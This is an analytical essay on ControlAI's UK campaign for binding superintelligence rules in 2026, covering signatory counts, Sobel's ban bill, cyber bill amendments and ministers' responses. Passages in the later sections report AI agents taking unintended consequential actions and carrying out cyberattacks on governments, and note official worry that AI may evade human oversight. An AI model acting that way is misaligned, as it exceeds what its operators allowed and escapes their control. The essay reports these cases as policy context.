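In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author posted the most detailed assessment of the campaign. They declare ties to ControlAI, let it comment on their draft, and conclude that it deserves more funding. They count 125 signatories as of 5 May, of whom 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with about three full-time staff working on UK parliamentarians. The assessment also compares the campaign with eight other British campaigns.

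| Campaign | Support counted | Time | Staff working on politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators | 16 months | about 3 |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | about 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 3–5 |
| Conservative Environment Network | over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 signatories | about 3 years | 0.5–2, informal |
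| Results UK | over 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's councillor pledge | 1,152 councillors | about 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | about 12 months | unknown |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |

ControlAI has recruited parliamentarians well for a small group with an unfamiliar cause and no contacts, but its record is weaker among MPs alone. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI had about 46 after 16 months. Those 16 months are counted from December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Recruitment also slowed after the campaign passed 100 signatories in early December 2025. It took five more months to reach 125, and at the end of July Ahmed still gave the figure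 as more than 125.

Reportedly, 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures. Unless there were far more than 160 meetings, about 45 signatories must have signed without one or already been supporters.

Another of their figures is wrong. They say that ControlAI reached about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians. For 125 signatories, that implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the Commons and the Lords together, so they seem to have counted the devolved signatories but not the devolved seats. Adding the roughly 280 seats in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland lowers the share to about 7.4 per cent. The 93 signatories at Westminster make up about 6.6 per cent of its members.

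Their figures on access to ministers help to explain why this support had so little effect on policy. Industry and its supporters had at least 530 meetings, 314 of them at the technology department, or about five a week there. ControlAI had about one meeting in total and none at that department. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone met the department 37 times, compared with 28 meetings for all the non-industry groups combined.

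The assessment measures recruitment, not whether signatures lead to laws. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in May 2005 to demand a climate change law, and 18 months later the government announced a bill in the Queen's Speech. ControlAI reached the 18-month point after starting its systematic briefings in May 2026, when the new session opened, apparently without a frontier AI bill. But Friends of the Earth had large advantages. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than a hundred organisations joined the coalition, and climate change was already widely accepted as a problem.

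## Since the summer of 2026: a ban refused and narrower powers proposed

By late July 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and was breaking up the technology department, which had run AI policy since the campaign began. Peers asked an urgent question about what this meant for AI and science, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Kanishka Narayan, who had answered Sobel on NC12 in June, was still responsible for AI, now as a Cabinet Office minister who attended cabinet. In September the campaign's supporters made a much bigger request.

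### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September Alex Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule to introduce the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". This goes well beyond the campaign statement, whose signatories asked for binding rules that a developer could obey while still working towards superintelligence. Because the bill also covers deployment and operation, a company could not avoid the ban by building the system abroad and running it in Britain.

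The prohibition alone would put no duties on a developer whose models are dangerous but fall short of superintelligence. Parliament could therefore have passed it without fulfilling Labour's manifesto promise.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers supported the bill in a letter to Burnham, which ControlAI published. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among others, and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". By May, 93 members at Westminster had signed the milder campaign statement. The two lists may not overlap completely, though John McDonnell and Lord Goldsmith are on both. Still, the letter is the best evidence that ControlAI could move members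 from supporting regulation to supporting prohibition, as García Martínez had planned.

The government answered that the bill was "not the right approach". Its second reading was due on 13 November, a Friday set aside for backbenchers' bills. Because ministers opposed it, Sobel had little hope of a full debate. The bill had not become law by December.

### "Effectively banned"

At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan went further and said that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his two reasons: Britain does not have the energy or data centres to build such a system, and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model of the usual kind there. He said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

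John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training a model on other people's work without permission can infringe copyright, but a developer may use its own material or buy licences. Infringement usually leads to a civil claim by the owner and is unlikely to be a criminal offence. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI as the closest the UK courts have come to testing the question. Getty dropped its training claim because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK.

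The Getty case also suggests that even if copyright stopped anyone from training a superintelligence in Britain, it might not stop a company from operating one trained elsewhere, whereas Sobel's bill would. Narayan did not address this gap. A shortage of electricity is not a prohibition, and Labour's manifesto had promised to make data centres easier to build. On 12 October, a few weeks after saying that superintelligence was in effect banned, Narayan told an audience at Imperial College that "we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence".

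### From refusal to amendment

Ministers did move on the cyber bill, which had by then reached the Lords. In August Lord Clement-Jones tabled a version of NC12 there (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Most of it follows Sobel's clause, but it puts duties on AI providers as well as data centre operators, so a company with a widely used AI system would have to install the means to shut it down and hold emergency exercises. Failing to do so could mean up to two years in prison. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Clement-Jones called the shutdown powers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system.

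Peers were also trying other routes. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service covers chatbots and large language models. In early September, UK Parliament listed another clause from Clement-Jones, on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for AISI.

In the Lords committee, around 1 September, ministers refused to extend the bill to AI developers. But on 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The refusal may have been less final than it sounded, since governments often resist a peer's amendment in committee while officials work on an alternative.

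The public change began on 7 September, when Narayan told the Commons in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported such cases. Typically, the operators had set an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days, and it alone decided how to do the task. Narayan also cited AISI tests, published in May, showing that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models were well ahead of that trend.

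On 23 September Narayan (2026) was still not committing himself to a law. He wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which Starmer's ministers had become reluctant to say.

On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the cyber bill's rules to protect better against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". His examples were near-miss reporting and ways for organisations to learn from AI incidents. He wrote that "we cannot rely solely on the companies", and announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. He also announced a wider programme to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software. Two pilots had already found and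 dealt with 1,352 such weaknesses.

His speech that day, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), was more forceful. He compared the present with 1833, when the state appointed its first factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but said that no country could isolate itself when capable models were openly available. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he told AI companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he announced no power to make them comply.

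### What the amendment would allow

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its own amendment to the cyber bill. Narayan had said that ministers would "consider proposals with parliamentarians", experts and the operators affected. Seven days is little time for that, so officials had probably started drafting before he spoke.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as understanding how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow, so ministers would settle much of the detail after the bill passed.

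Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment goes much further, giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their products and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that do not comply. These powers could reach developers anywhere in the world. If an energy company or a data centre used a foreign model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill. Smith also complains that the government introduced the clause so late that Monday 26 October was likely to be the only real chance to examine it.

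The two accounts are compatible, because a clause that leaves the detail to later regulations can have a modest stated purpose and still be applied broadly. On either account, the amendment differs from NC12 in most respects.

| | NC12 | Government amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To stop an AI system during a catastrophe | To learn from AI cyber security incidents and prevent repeats |
| Who has duties | Data centre operators | AI developers that count as critical suppliers, in Smith's reading |
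| Main powers | Shutdown orders, backed by compulsory equipment and exercises | Inspection, testing and sanctions, in the same reading |
| When ministers could act | In an emergency likely to cause large-scale harm | At their broad discretion, in the same reading |
| Still to come | Regulations to create the powers | Regulations, after consultation with industry |

Neither description of the government's amendment includes Sobel's main idea, an emergency power to switch off an AI system. If Smith is right about the testing, the government had come closer to Labour's manifesto promise than to NC12, though only for models that essential services depend on. The inspection and enforcement powers also sound more like Clement-Jones's clause on AISI than his shutdown clause.

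### Why ministers moved

The summer's incidents are the best-supported explanation, because Narayan himself gave them as a reason for acting. His statement came one day before Sobel's bill and four days before the letter to Burnham. The incidents do not explain everything, since most of them had presumably happened by the time ministers refused to cover AI developers at the start of September. But more news followed, and by early October Breese was writing about reports that AI agents from American companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

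Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on social media around 9 September. He said AI companies were failing to act responsibly and that he believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Breese credits him with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention. He resigned too late to have prompted the statement of 7 September, but he probably added to the pressure in October, when Narayan spoke of "extraordinary predictions from both companies and employees" and said the public was right to expect the government to take them seriously.

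AISI's advice explains the direction of the policy better than its timing. Ministers had been citing the institute's work on loss of control since at least November 2025 without proposing a law. In 2026 AISI had new evidence. It had measured a rapid increase in what the models could do and had reported an incident of its own. Government officials could put that evidence in front of a minister far more easily than ControlAI could.

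Pressure from peers is the most likely reason the government responded with an amendment to the cyber bill. It was already in the Lords, where the government could lose a vote, and peers had tabled amendments that would bring AI into it. An offer from ministers before the report stage might have won over peers who would otherwise have voted for something stronger. No minister gave this as a reason, but offering concessions is a normal way for a government to handle a bill in the Lords.

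The campaign's most plausible contribution also came through the Lords, where it probably helped to keep AI emergencies on the list of amendments that ministers had to answer. Clement-Jones had described ControlAI's proposals to the House in January, and his shutdown clause follows a text that the group had helped to draft, according to people close to ControlAI. But there is no sign of the campaign's wording in what the government wrote. The Cabinet Office defined loss of control as AI systems that "evade human oversight", which is closer to the phrase the head of MI5 had used a year earlier than to NC12's "escape human oversight". Narayan's written statement of 12 October does not mention superintelligence, Sobel's bill or the letter.

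The call for a ban may have made narrower powers look like a reasonable compromise. Ministers have not said so, but they would have little reason to admit it. The timing gives this explanation only weak support, because ministers were already exploring new powers before Sobel introduced the bill.

Others in Parliament also asked for rules on developers, but for different reasons. In a report on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for immediate action and criticised the freedom of large AI companies to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee's chair, Lord Alton, had signed the campaign statement, but the report concentrates on discrimination, privacy and redress, with examples including sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners.

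### Burnham's principles and Reynolds's refusal

On 18 November Byrne's committee published a report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth*. Burnham appeared before a Commons committee on 30 November and told MPs, including Byrne, that "humans have to remain in control of this technology". In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) published the transcript and wrote that the prime minister had picked up many of the principles in *Guardrails for growth*.

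Burnham set out four principles. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the AI companies, should check whether developers are managing the risks. Governments should maximise AI's benefits while limiting its harms. The second and third are close to what Labour had been expected to put into its frontier AI bill, but Burnham offered them as the start of an international conversation. He wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency.

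The signatories of the September letter had asked Burnham to use the G20 too, and he told Labour's conference later that month that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency. The letter came first, so they may have influenced him. However, any prime minister who wanted an international agreement on AI and was about to chair the G20 would have thought of using it, and Burnham proposed a code of conduct rather than the prohibition they had asked for.

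Burnham was unusually open about what had shaped his view, and read the committee parts of a letter he had received from AISI the day before. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AI companies were already using AI to build their next models. Burnham also credited talks with other leaders and with the companies, including Anthropic, and said that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. By his account, AISI and the companies influenced his change of tone much more than backbenchers did.

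Six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a new law. He told the BBC on 6 December that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away, Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. The most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China. If British rules cut off the country's access to them, he said, that "would be counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He also rejected compulsory outside testing before release and preferred to leave AI to the regulators of each sector, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, noted that his remarks followed a week of warnings from MI6 and Burnham.

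Reynolds and Burnham can both be right if independent checks should come through an international agreement rather than British law. Reynolds's position is harder to reconcile with the October amendment, at least as Smith reads it, because the amendment would let ministers make some foreign developers test their models. Ministers might answer that rules for suppliers of hospitals and power stations are different from a condition on every release.

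His worry about access has some basis. In October Narayan had described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to "retain" AISI's access to models before release, which suggests that Britain could not take it for granted. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU has a far broader AI law but its figure is only four percentage points higher, so the loss of access from such a law looks modest, unless the delayed models are the ones Britain most needs for its cyber defences.

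Reynolds's argument is also stronger against the campaign statement than against Sobel's ban. Banning superintelligence would not remove any model that British companies now use, but compulsory testing might. Peter Kyle had proposed testing under independent oversight before Labour came to power.
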